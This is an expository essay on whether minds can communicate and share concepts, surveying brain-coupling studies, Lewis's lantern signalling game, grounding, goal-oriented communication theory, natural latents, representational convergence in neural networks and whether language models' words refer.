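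On this account, a hearer can follow the instructions only as far as their own experience allows. While Mary was in her black-and-white room, nobody could have instructed her to imagine red, because she had no experience of colour to draw on. Dor accepts that some private experience always remains inexpressible. This is a mild form of the limited communication thesis, since the brother understood a good deal about the hotel without having visited it.

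### One story in two brains

If hearers build thoughts from a speaker's instructions, their brains might come to behave somewhat like the speaker's. Stephens, Silbert and Hasson (2010), in *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication*, tested this with functional MRI. A woman lay in a scanner and told an unrehearsed 15-minute story about something that had happened to her in her first year of high school. Eleven people later heard the recording while in the scanner. For each place in the brain, the researchers used the speaker's activity to predict the listener's activity in the same place:

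v<sub>listener</sub>(t) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> β<sub>τ</sub> v<sub>speaker</sub>(t + τ)

Here v is activity, t is a moment in the story, and τ is one of nine time shifts between −6 and +6 seconds. The weights β show how much each shift contributes. If the negative shifts contribute most, the speaker's activity comes before the listener's.

The prediction worked in many brain areas, including some involved in hearing, language and thinking about other people. In most of them, the listeners' activity lagged behind the speaker's by one to three seconds. In some frontal areas and the striatum, the listeners' activity came first, which Stephens and colleagues took as a sign that the listeners were predicting what she would say.

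Two controls suggest that this coupling depended on understanding the story. The researchers found no significant coupling when 11 people who knew no Russian listened to a story in Russian, or when they compared the English speaker's brain activity during a different story with that of people who had heard the first one. Liu, Piazza and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy*, measured brain activity with light instead of a scanner and again found delayed coupling that disappeared when listeners couldn't understand the language. Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes (2012), in *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, separated content from sound by playing videos of two speakers, one on top of the other, and asking each listener to attend to one speaker. People who saw and heard the same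 things were therefore following different stories.

The evidence that stronger coupling goes with better understanding is weaker. Six raters scored the listeners' written accounts of the story, and the scores correlated with the extent of coupling at 0.55, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P < 0.07). For brain areas where listeners' activity preceded the speaker's, the correlation was 0.75 (P < 0.01). Leaving out one unusual listener raised the correlations to 0.76 and 0.93, so one person could change the results substantially in a sample of only 11 listeners.

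Coupling of this kind doesn't show what the two brains have in common. In a face-to-face conversation, it could come from gestures or tone of voice as well as from words. To isolate the words, *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts* (Zada, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) studied five pairs of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients talked about whatever they liked. The researchers ran the transcripts through GPT-2, an early language model, which produced a list of 1,600 numbers for each word. The list depends on the words that came before, so "cold" gets different numbers when it describes a person than when it describes the weather.

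The researchers trained a simple model to predict a speaker's brain activity from these lists. They then used the model, without retraining it, to predict the listener's activity in parts of the conversation it hadn't seen. This also worked in the other direction, from listener to speaker. They used 203 electrodes for speaking and 133 for listening. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (2023), a preprint of the study, reported that the match was closest between the speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before a word began and the listener's about 125 milliseconds after.

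Lists that changed with a word's context predicted the other person's brain activity better than lists that stayed the same every time the word appeared, and better than descriptions of the words' grammar or pronunciation. Random lists were almost useless. However, the direct coupling between the two brains was usually stronger than the part GPT-2's numbers could account for, so the conversations must have linked the brains in other ways too.

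The researchers describe this as transmitting thoughts, which is the conduit metaphor again. But the patients only heard and saw each other, and each brain produced its own thoughts. The coupling doesn't show that those thoughts were the same, either. Two brains could keep in step while working differently, like Leibniz's two clocks. Stephens and colleagues couldn't tell whether speaking and listening involved the same nerve cells. GPT-2's lists mix grammar, meaning and context, and Zada and colleagues caution that a successful prediction can't be credited to any one of these. People who understand a story also tend to be amused or worried at the same moments, which could produce some of the coupling even if each person pictured a different school.

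In a larger study, *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 pairs of people while they talked to each other, and found overlap within individual brains as well as between them. Across 11 brain regions, about 80% of the model's success came from responses to language that were the same whether a person was speaking or listening. This may help to explain how hearers can work out what speakers mean, since both seem to have much the same brain systems for language. Coupling between partners was strongest in areas associated with social cognition, so some of it may reflect how people keep track of each other rather than the meanings of particular words.

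### One lantern or two?

People can also communicate perfectly when nothing settles whether their thoughts are alike. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis showed how signals can acquire a use without any prior agreement in words. In one of his examples, set in the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church watches whether British troops leave by land or by sea and signals to Paul Revere with lanterns. Revere must then warn people which way the troops are coming, and both men want the warning to be correct.

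Suppose the two routes are equally likely and the sexton can hang either one lantern or two. He has four possible strategies, because there are two signals he could give for each route. Revere also has four, because there are two warnings he could give for each signal. This table shows how often each of the 16 pairs of strategies succeeds:

| Sexton's strategy | Revere: one = land, two = sea | Revere: one = sea, two = land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
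|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land = one, sea = two | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Land = two, sea = one | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, two always fail, and the other 12 succeed half the time. The two perfect pairs use the lanterns in opposite ways, so neither signal is naturally better for either route. Once the men have settled on one of these pairs, neither can do better by changing only his own strategy.

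They could even reach a perfect pair by trial and error. Suppose the sexton has a box for each route, with one ball for each signal, and Revere has a box for each signal, with one ball for each warning. The sexton draws a ball from the box for the route he observes and sends that signal. Revere then draws from the box for the signal he sees and gives that warning. If the warning is correct, each man puts his ball back and adds another of the same kind. If it is wrong, they only put the balls back. Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that with two equally likely routes, this process leads to one of the perfect pairs with probability 1.

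Nothing in the game mentions what either man imagines. Suppose the sexton's mind goes from a route r to an idea i(r), and from that idea to a signal s(i(r)). Now let p be a function that swaps his ideas of land and sea, and let p<sup>−1</sup> reverse the swap. If he starts with the swapped ideas but also connects them to the lanterns in the opposite way, his signals don't change:

s(p<sup>−1</sup>(p(i(r)))) = s(i(r))

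Revere could never discover the swap from the lanterns and would have no reason to care about it. The same is true of any swap in Revere's mind. This is a simple version of Locke's case of the violets and marigolds. But the game does require each man to tell the two possibilities apart, because a sexton whose mind was in the same state whichever way the troops went could do no better than chance.

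The game doesn't settle everything about the signals' meaning either. One lantern might mean "The troops are coming by land" or "Warn people about the land route". As long as Revere always responds the same way, it doesn't matter which interpretation is correct. If he later decides to stay at home, the sexton might accuse him of disobeying an order, and Revere might say that he had only received news.

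### Checking that the other person has understood

In the lantern game, a wrong warning reveals a misunderstanding. In conversation, people usually try to catch misunderstandings sooner, a process the American psychologist Herbert Clark called grounding. In "Grounding in Communication" (1991), he and Susan Brennan argued that a speaker can't add to what two people both take for granted just by saying something. The hearer also has to give some evidence of having understood it.

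Evidence that a hearer has understood can be weak or strong. The hearer may keep paying attention, say "yeah", or reply in a way that makes sense. The neuroscience paper *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* gives "yeah" as an example of a response that reinforces shared understanding. But people also say it when they have misunderstood, so some situations call for stronger evidence. A waiter may nod at an order for coffee but read back an order for nine people, and a pharmacist taking a prescription by phone will probably repeat the dose. Clark and Brennan held that people look for enough evidence for their current purposes while trying to minimize their combined effort.

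Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had observed this in an experiment they published in 1986. Two people, separated by a screen, each had the same 12 abstract figures, and one told the other what order to put them in. They did this six times, with a new order each time. At first, a speaker might describe a figure as someone ice skating with both arms stuck out in front, and the listener might ask a question or suggest another description. By the end, the speaker could just say "the ice skater." Speakers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the last.

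The two partners may have seen quite different skaters in the same shape. They only had to agree on which card it was, and they could soon tell from the next card on the table whether they had agreed.

Understanding seems to depend on being able to respond as well as on hearing the words. In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark reported that people who overheard such conversations from the beginning were worse at arranging the figures than the listeners who took part. The overhearers heard the same instructions, but they couldn't ask, "Wait, which way is he facing?"

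### Strangers with no common code

Clark's partners both spoke English, but the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked what two parties could achieve without a common language. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2012), they defined successful communication by its effects on the world rather than by a match between thoughts. A "user" wants to achieve a goal and can exchange signals with a "server", which may be a person or a machine. The user doesn't know how the server interprets signals, but it has a test that indicates whether it is making progress towards the goal.

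The test must be safe and viable. It is safe if it never passes when the user has failed, or does so only with very low probability. It is viable if, with every server the user might meet, the user can behave in at least one way that will make it pass. For example, a woman trying to buy tea in a country whose language she doesn't know can taste what she gets. Her test is safe if she never mistakes another drink for tea, and viable if some words or gestures would get her a cup of tea in every café she might enter.

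The goal must also be forgiving, meaning that early mistakes don't make it impossible to achieve. Ordering tea is forgiving if the customer has enough money for a few wrong drinks. Learning from a stranger which wire to cut on a bomb is unforgiving, because a single misunderstanding could set it off.

The main theorem says that if the goal is forgiving and the test is safe and viable for a whole class of servers, there is a single strategy that will achieve the goal with every server in that class. The strategy is a search:

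1. List every possible way of interpreting and answering the server's signals, as a list of computer programs.
2. Try the programs for a limited time, giving shorter ones a larger share of it.
3. Stop if the test passes.
4. Otherwise, go back with a higher time limit and try more programs.

The search eventually reaches every program and gives it enough time, so it can't miss one that works. The viable test guarantees that such a program exists, and the safe test keeps the user from settling for one that fails. For goals that never end, such as keeping a machine running, the user does something similar but switches to a new program whenever the test detects a problem.

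This search would be far too slow for ordering tea. If the right program is ℓ binary digits long and runs for T steps, the search takes roughly 2<sup>ℓ</sup> × T steps. A program of 10 digits multiplies the work by about a thousand, and one of 20 digits by about a million. No cleverer strategy can avoid this slowdown in every case, because a server might ignore everyone who doesn't begin with a secret password of ℓ digits, and a user who knows nothing about the password can only guess.

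More informative feedback can make the search much shorter. Suppose a traveller knows that eight words stand for eight objects, but not which word means which object. There are 40,320 possible dictionaries. If she can test only a whole dictionary at a time, and each test takes a minute, she may need 28 days without a break. Testing one word at a time, by asking for an object and seeing what she gets, would take at most 28 wrong guesses.

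Having some idea of what to expect also helps. Juba and Sudan showed in 2011 that the search can be efficient when the two parties begin with sufficiently compatible beliefs about each other. People rarely have to start at the top of the list, because they can usually guess something about each other. The tea drinker can guess that the man behind the counter sells drinks, wants to be paid and will follow her finger if she points.

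The search stops at the first interpretation that passes the test, even if the server meant something else. Suppose a newcomer to a village finds that when she says "dob" at the market, the stallholder gives her ripe pears. She takes the word to mean "ripe", but he uses it for pears that arrived that day. She will discover her mistake if hard pears arrive one morning, but if the pears always arrive ripe, she may use the word without trouble for the rest of her life. The linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" could be in a similar position, except that Quine doubted there was any further fact for the linguist to get right or wrong.

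Goldreich, Juba and Sudan don't count such a misunderstanding as a failure if it never affects the goal. This is reasonable when the goal is to buy pears, and it explains how people can trade despite the wide differences researchers have found in their conceptions of a penguin or a plant. But people sometimes talk to let someone know how they feel. A widow may get all the practical help she asks for and still wonder whether her friend understands her grief. His questions, and what he remembers a month later, can give her good evidence that he does. But if her goal is for him to feel exactly what she feels, she has no safe test, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any amount of talking will achieve it.

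## Would differently built minds form the same concepts?

A widow's friend can make a fair guess at her grief because he has a similar brain and has probably lost people himself. We can't assume that a mind from another planet, or one that runs on a computer, is so similar to ours. Some writers expect such minds to be stranger than we can easily imagine, while others think any capable mind will arrive at some of our concepts. Both may be right, since an intelligent being could hardly do without arithmetic but could sort cars, dogs or songs in many workable ways. Experiments on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, have found broad similarities between systems that learned from very different material. It isn't yet clear how much of the similarity comes from the world and how much from the people who supplied the material.

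### Petunias and counting machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People and petunias have a common ancestor and still share some machinery, including ATP synthase, a rotating molecule that has hardly changed in two billion years. Two AIs need not share anything like this. He pictures all human minds as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds, and compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, because it covers so many different things.

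He supports this by counting. Even if we consider only minds that a trillion binary digits can specify, there are about 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> possible designs. Each design is another chance for a claim that all of them do something to be false, and for a claim that at least one does it to be true.

The number of possible minds is a good reason to be suspicious of claims about all minds, but it doesn't refute any of them by itself. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, holds for every one of the infinitely many right-angled triangles. The count also includes designs that no engineer would build and no process of evolution would reach.

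In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) considered the minds that a search would actually find. He expected that we could talk to intelligent aliens if they cooperated, because they would have faced the same limits on space, time and materials as we have. They would need the idea of a thing to keep track of materials, and the idea of a goal to decide how to spend their time.

Minsky also relied on what he called the sparseness principle. When fairly simple processes produce two similar things, he wrote, "those things will tend to be identical". He and his student Daniel Bobrow found an example when they examined the simplest few thousand Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols by following a short list of rules. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted,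 in effect, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that a growing mind would find this way of counting long before it found another, because even the simplest alternative would be far more complicated.

Minsky thought arithmetic was an island with nothing similar nearby, and invited readers to try changing it. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. By the time you have repaired everything else, you have only given the old numbers new names. If you treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 is the same as 0, and 4 + 5 is 3. Minsky argued that this happens because there are very few short lists of rules, each with endless consequences. If you alter one consequence, probably no other short list produces the altered result.

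Minsky overstated his case when he called the second of these systems useless for keeping track of real things. We use a similar system when we say that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. But a shepherd who had only clock arithmetic couldn't tell a flock of 3 from a flock of 15, so he would soon need ordinary numbers as well.

A more serious problem is that what counts as simple depends on what a mind is made of. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) cites a standard theorem that limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose computers, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce a given result differ by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the result is. But that amount could be larger than the whole program for counting, so the theorem is least useful for the very simple ideas that Minsky cared about. His case for arithmetic still seems strong because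 counting is so useful, but he had tested it on only one kind of machine.

Minsky thought sparseness might also settle Locke's worry about colours. If two people meant different things by "green" and never noticed, one meaning would probably be much more complicated than the other, and both would have learned the simpler one. This argument works well against meanings like Kripke's "quus", which needs a special rule for numbers from 57 upwards. It doesn't help with Locke's two men, because seeing violets as blue is no simpler than seeing them as yellow.

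Minsky called his arguments very weak and accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. That leaves plenty of room for the strange minds Yudkowsky describes. An alien could, for example, count exactly as we do but have no concept of a birthday.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) try to prove when one mind can be sure that what it means by a concept can be worked out from another mind's concepts. Wentworth also defends the broader hypothesis that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstract concepts.

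A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain what it observes. Temperature is one example. Take two samples of gas, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, from opposite ends of a tank that has settled down to a steady state. Once you know the temperature, Λ, studying the molecules in one sample tells you almost nothing more about the molecules in the other. This is the mediation condition:

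P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ)

You can also find the temperature by measuring either sample alone. This is the redundancy condition:

Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell require only that H(Λ | X<sub>i</sub>) ≤ ε for every part i, where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing that part, and ε is small. A looser version of redundancy requires only that you can still recover Λ after dropping any one part. With two parts the versions are the same, since dropping one leaves the other.

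A biased coin shows how the conditions work. Suppose it lands heads a proportion Λ of the time, and Carol, who doesn't know Λ, tosses it 1,000 times and then another 1,000. If she knew Λ, she would learn nothing about the second batch from the first, so the mediation condition holds. She can also estimate Λ from either batch. If Λ is 0.7, each batch will usually contain between 670 and 730 heads. Λ is therefore approximately a natural latent. It wouldn't be if each batch were a single toss, because she could learn very little about Λ from one toss.

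Now let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. Carol can nearly always tell this from the second batch too, unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, compared with 1 bit if she had seen nothing. But Λ′ doesn't meet the mediation condition, because even if Carol knows that the first batch was mostly heads, learning that it had 950 heads should change what she expects from the second.

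The central result is that if one variable accounts for everything two parts have in common, and another can be worked out from either part alone, then the first determines the second. For example, anyone who knows the coin's bias can tell which side came up more often, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

To apply this to two minds, Wentworth and Lorell imagine Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same surroundings. They make three assumptions:

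1. Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.
2. They make the same predictions, so that P<sub>A</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>) = P<sub>B</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>).
3. Each uses a latent variable that meets the mediation condition.

Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition. The "if" half follows from the result about the coin. For the "only if" half, suppose Bob just memorises X<sub>1</sub>. His record meets the mediation condition trivially, so Alice must be able to calculate her variable from X<sub>1</sub> alone. Since he might have memorised X<sub>2</sub> instead, she must also be able to calculate it from X<sub>2</sub>.

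Bob can meet the theorem's conditions without having a theory. If he remembers the speed of every molecule at one end of the tank, Alice can calculate the temperature from what he knows, even if he has never thought of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell plausibly suggest, but don't prove, that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because no smaller amount of information would account for the connection between the parts.

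If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's variable determines the other's. Even this theorem doesn't solve Quine's problem about "gavagai". A rabbit is present exactly when undetached rabbit parts are present, so each fact determines the other, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either translation.

The assumptions also exclude some of the hardest cases, such as a bat and a birdwatcher, who don't observe the same things and so can't make the same predictions. Hu, who has a different formal account of concepts, points out that a one-line dictionary entry can explain "horse" to a Chinese speaker, while people who have never come across a horse would need a long description.

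A natural latent doesn't always exist, either. There may well be one for dogs. An essay also called *Natural Latents* suggests that any two random sets of 1,000 or more dogs would give roughly the same picture of what dogs are like in general. It is harder to see what the natural latent for weeds would be, because whether a dandelion is a weed depends on the gardener.

### Do neural networks converge?

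*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started a debate about whether such convergence is already happening by proposing that neural networks with different tasks and data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows cast by the same world.

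To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave pictures to one and the pictures' captions to the other. Each model turns each item into a vector, and the items with the most similar vectors are an item's nearest neighbours. If N<sub>A</sub>(i) and N<sub>B</sub>(i) are the k nearest neighbours of item i in the two models, its score is the share they have in common:

s<sub>i</sub> = |N<sub>A</sub>(i) ∩ N<sub>B</sub>(i)| / k

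Suppose k is 10. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The overall score is the average across all items.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that succeeded at more tasks had more similar representations. When they compared vision models with language models, the better language models also tended to match the vision models better. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that even the best-matched pair shared, on average, fewer than two of ten neighbours. With 1,024 captioned pictures, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether to call 0.16 strong or poor alignment.

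They also explained why perfect agreement might be possible. Some networks learn to make two things similar to the extent that they turn up together more often than chance would predict:

K(a, b) = log<sub>2</sub> [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If cups appear in 10% of scenes and saucers in 5%, they would appear together by chance in 0.5%. If they actually appear together in 4%, that is eight times as often, and their similarity is 3 (the base-2 logarithm of 8). A network that learned from photographs and one that learned from descriptions of the same scenes would arrive at the same number, as long as neither source left anything out. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that real photographs and descriptions do leave things out. They noted that a sentence can't fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph.

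In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported what seemed a more striking result. Their method, vec2vec, translates one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text in both. It relies partly on checking that a vector translated into the second model's space and back returns to where it started. That check isn't enough by itself, because a dictionary that translates "dog" as "Tuesday" can also be reversed without error. The translated vectors must also form the same overall pattern as the second model's own vectors. Jha and colleagues reported that translations between quite different models were close to the correct vectors.

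The idea resembles how Kawakita's team matched colours after removing their labels. The success of vec2vec suggests that text models share a good deal of structure, but these models all learned from human writing. Any shared structure could come from the world people write about or from how they write about it.

### Sparse galleries and crowded ones

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise simply because the models are bigger. Unrelated models can look alike by chance when their vectors have many dimensions and researchers test a limited number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

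To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that each picture went with the wrong caption, recalculated the scores, and repeated this many times. They counted only similarity that stood out from the shuffled results. Most of the apparent convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. Models still tended to share nearest neighbours, although the distances to those neighbours didn't match. Similarly, the bakery can be the nearest shop to the school on two maps, even if it is 100 metres away on one and a kilometre away on the other.

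Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much the shared neighbours show. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be another car just because nothing else is close. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as starting points and looked for their neighbours in much larger collections:

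| Neighbours compared | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared on the larger collections. The measure therefore probably doesn't fail just because a collection is large, although some of these pairs were very closely related, such as two sizes of the same language model. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of a fixed number, vision models continued to match language models about as well as before. Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, so the original scores, and the shared neighbours that survived Gröger's correction, may reflect only broad categories.

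Poor captions explain some of the mismatch. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions improved the match, but Koepke and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after 100 to 250 words. Even then, the correlation between distances in a vision model and those in a language model was only 51–58% of the best correlation they found between vision models. They concluded that the two kinds of model have overlapping Umwelten, to use von Uexküll's word, rather than one shared picture of reality.

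Some of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh's theoretical argument implies that distances should match, but the neighbour score doesn't measure them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until its defenders specify which transformations they will ignore. If they ignore enough stretching and bending, almost any two models will match on a limited set of items, but hardly any will if they ignore only transformations that preserve distances.

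Matching scores also don't settle what a representation is about. Suppose a network enters a certain state when it is shown photographs of dogs, and also when it is shown some photographs of wolves in snow. The state could represent dogs, in which case the network is wrong about the wolves, or it could represent anything that is either a dog or a wolf in snow, in which case the network makes no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Comparing the network with a second one that has the same state and the same pattern of similarities wouldn't solve it, because the scores would be the same on either interpretation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore suggests that a better version of the hypothesis may need to include how systems use their representations in tasks.

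*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the claim that different kinds of model have similar structures, but rejects the Platonic explanation. In Huh's account, the underlying reality is a set of probabilities of events. The paper argues that these probabilities aren't a representation, so the models' representations can't be converging on them. Huh could reply that the models converge on a representation of those probabilities, but this makes it more important to say which one.

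### The world, human data or similar design?

A small experiment shows how much a shared design can contribute. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught artificial agents words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", by pairing them with pictures. The program treated the words as arbitrary labels, so the agents had no prior information about them. The simplest type of agent averaged the vectors of all the pictures it had seen for each word, then gave a new picture the word whose average was closest.

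Some words stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs. Others covered two categories that were either fairly similar or very different in appearance, according to the vision model. The agents learned the ordinary categories best, did well with similar pairs and performed close to chance with very different ones. Vera then tested pairs whose similarity in appearance didn't match their similarity in meaning. Appearance explained about 25% of the variation in accuracy that meaning left unexplained, while meaning explained only 0.2% of the variation that appearance left unexplained.

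Agents that had learned from different pictures also came to use the words in the same way. But comparisons with agents that received no feedback from one another showed that most of this agreement came from the vision model, which was the same for every agent and which Vera kept fixed throughout. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that differently built minds would agree, but it shows that minds with the same perceptual system need very little conversation to settle on a shared vocabulary, as long as the words group things that look alike to them. People also use many words, such as "gift" and "pet", that group things that don't look alike.

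Similar design may also account for some of the agreement between larger networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want AI systems to resemble people, and that the available computer chips favour certain designs. They also suggest that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that fewer representations will work for many tasks than for one. These pressures resemble Minsky's sparseness and, unlike engineers' preferences, might also apply to alien brains.

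Human data is probably even more important. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement between vision and language models is expected given the overlapping material on the internet, though they didn't test this explanation. Photographs are human products, just as captions are. People photograph weddings far more often than drains, and they usually put what they care about in the middle of the frame. A network trained on these pictures may learn human categories because people's choices of what to photograph and how to frame it already reflect them.

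Some evidence suggests that the world contributes as well. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which artificial networks represent images in ways that resemble activity in the brain's visual system. Brains are made of living cells and don't learn to see from the internet, so a shared design or shared training files can't fully explain the resemblance. Both may have developed a good way to pick out objects in a world where edges, surfaces and shadows follow regular patterns.

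But the world may contain more regularities than any one mind uses. Computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that brains rely on "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let them predict what will happen without working through every detail.

Wolfram thinks there are infinitely many such pockets, and that today's networks may already contain millions of concepts we have no words for. He notes that people could invent a word for every detailed pattern of cloud but haven't needed to. A creature that lived by soaring on air currents might have hundreds of such words.

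The evidence so far best supports the view that minds converge on broad categories, and that the world, human data and similar design all contribute. The world probably contributes most to convergence on counting and on quantities like temperature, which many separate observations reveal and which are useful for almost any purpose. It probably contributes less to convergence on finer distinctions, which depend more on a mind's senses and aims.

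Researchers could learn more by training one network on internet text and another, with a very different design, on film from randomly placed cameras. If the second network also grouped dogs together and separated them from foxes, the choices of photographers and caption writers could hardly explain it. But the second network might instead group things by whether they were wet or dry, and still predict its own film very well.

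## Do language models share human concepts?

A network that learned only from randomly placed cameras might sort what it sees by wetness. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from human writing, so if any artificial system has picked up human concepts, it should be one of them.

Sharing a concept might mean referring to the same things, having the same pattern of similarities between concepts, or using the concept in the same way to reason and act. The three tests give different results. A model's words probably refer to the same things ours do, though philosophers dispute this. Its pattern of similarities matches ours for broad categories but much less well in the details, especially for concepts involving the body. Some human concepts also affect how at least one model reasons and behaves.

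### How a model comes to represent a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a text it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first records little more than which token it is. The model then passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so a word's vector depends on its context, as it did in GPT-2. Finally, the model uses the last token's vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

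In training, a computer compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's settings slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody tells the model what any word means. But "lemon" and "lime" appear in similar sentences, so a model that gives them similar vectors can apply what it has learned about one to the other. Afterwards, developers usually train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant.

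Broad categories appear early in training. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-7B, an open model, at 57 points during its training. They report that agreement between the model's word groupings and human categories reached 80% of its final level within the first tenth of training.

### The octopus and the dictionary

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that this kind of training can't teach a model what words mean. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, on separate islands with a telegraph cable between them. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

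The octopus can manage small talk. When A describes a catapult she has made for coconuts, it can reply that the catapult sounds like a great idea, because B used to say things like that. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help her.

The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning connects the form of language, such as marks and sounds, with something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate.
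2. A system that learns only from form never observes what the form connects with.
3. So it can't learn meaning.

The bear example is a poor test of this. People have written a lot about bears and sticks, so a present-day model would have plenty of sensible advice for A. But Bender and Koller also pointed out that if somebody put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it couldn't tell which was the coconut, and reading more telegrams wouldn't obviously help.

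The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had described a similar difficulty in 1990, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would look up one string of symbols and find only more symbols to look up. Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to an ability to pick things out with the senses, then building others from these. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

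Many current models learn from pictures as well as text, and can easily pick out a coconut in a photograph. Bender and Koller's octopus argument doesn't cover these models, because it concerns training on form alone. Harnad wanted more than labelled photographs: he had in mind a system that could find and sort real objects. Even so, his zebra example suggests that a model may not need to connect every word directly to the senses.

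### Ants, Luke and Peano

Externalists deny that a speaker needs some contact with a thing to refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend called Luke texts you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved the result.

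Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one false sentence about him in a short article. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, much as Putnam's "elm" referred to elms. Suppose a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence. If Luke's ignorance doesn't stop his word from referring, the model's ignorance shouldn't either. People have used the words in its training text to talk about things, and this history can settle what a word refers to even if the model has no access to it.

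Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, though they don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer. They consider the objection that a model can't belong to a speech community because it has no intentions. A demanding version of the objection would require Luke to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano, who is in fact Gödel. A more plausible version requires only that he intend, perhaps without ever thinking about it, to use the name as others do. Small children seem to manage this, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can.

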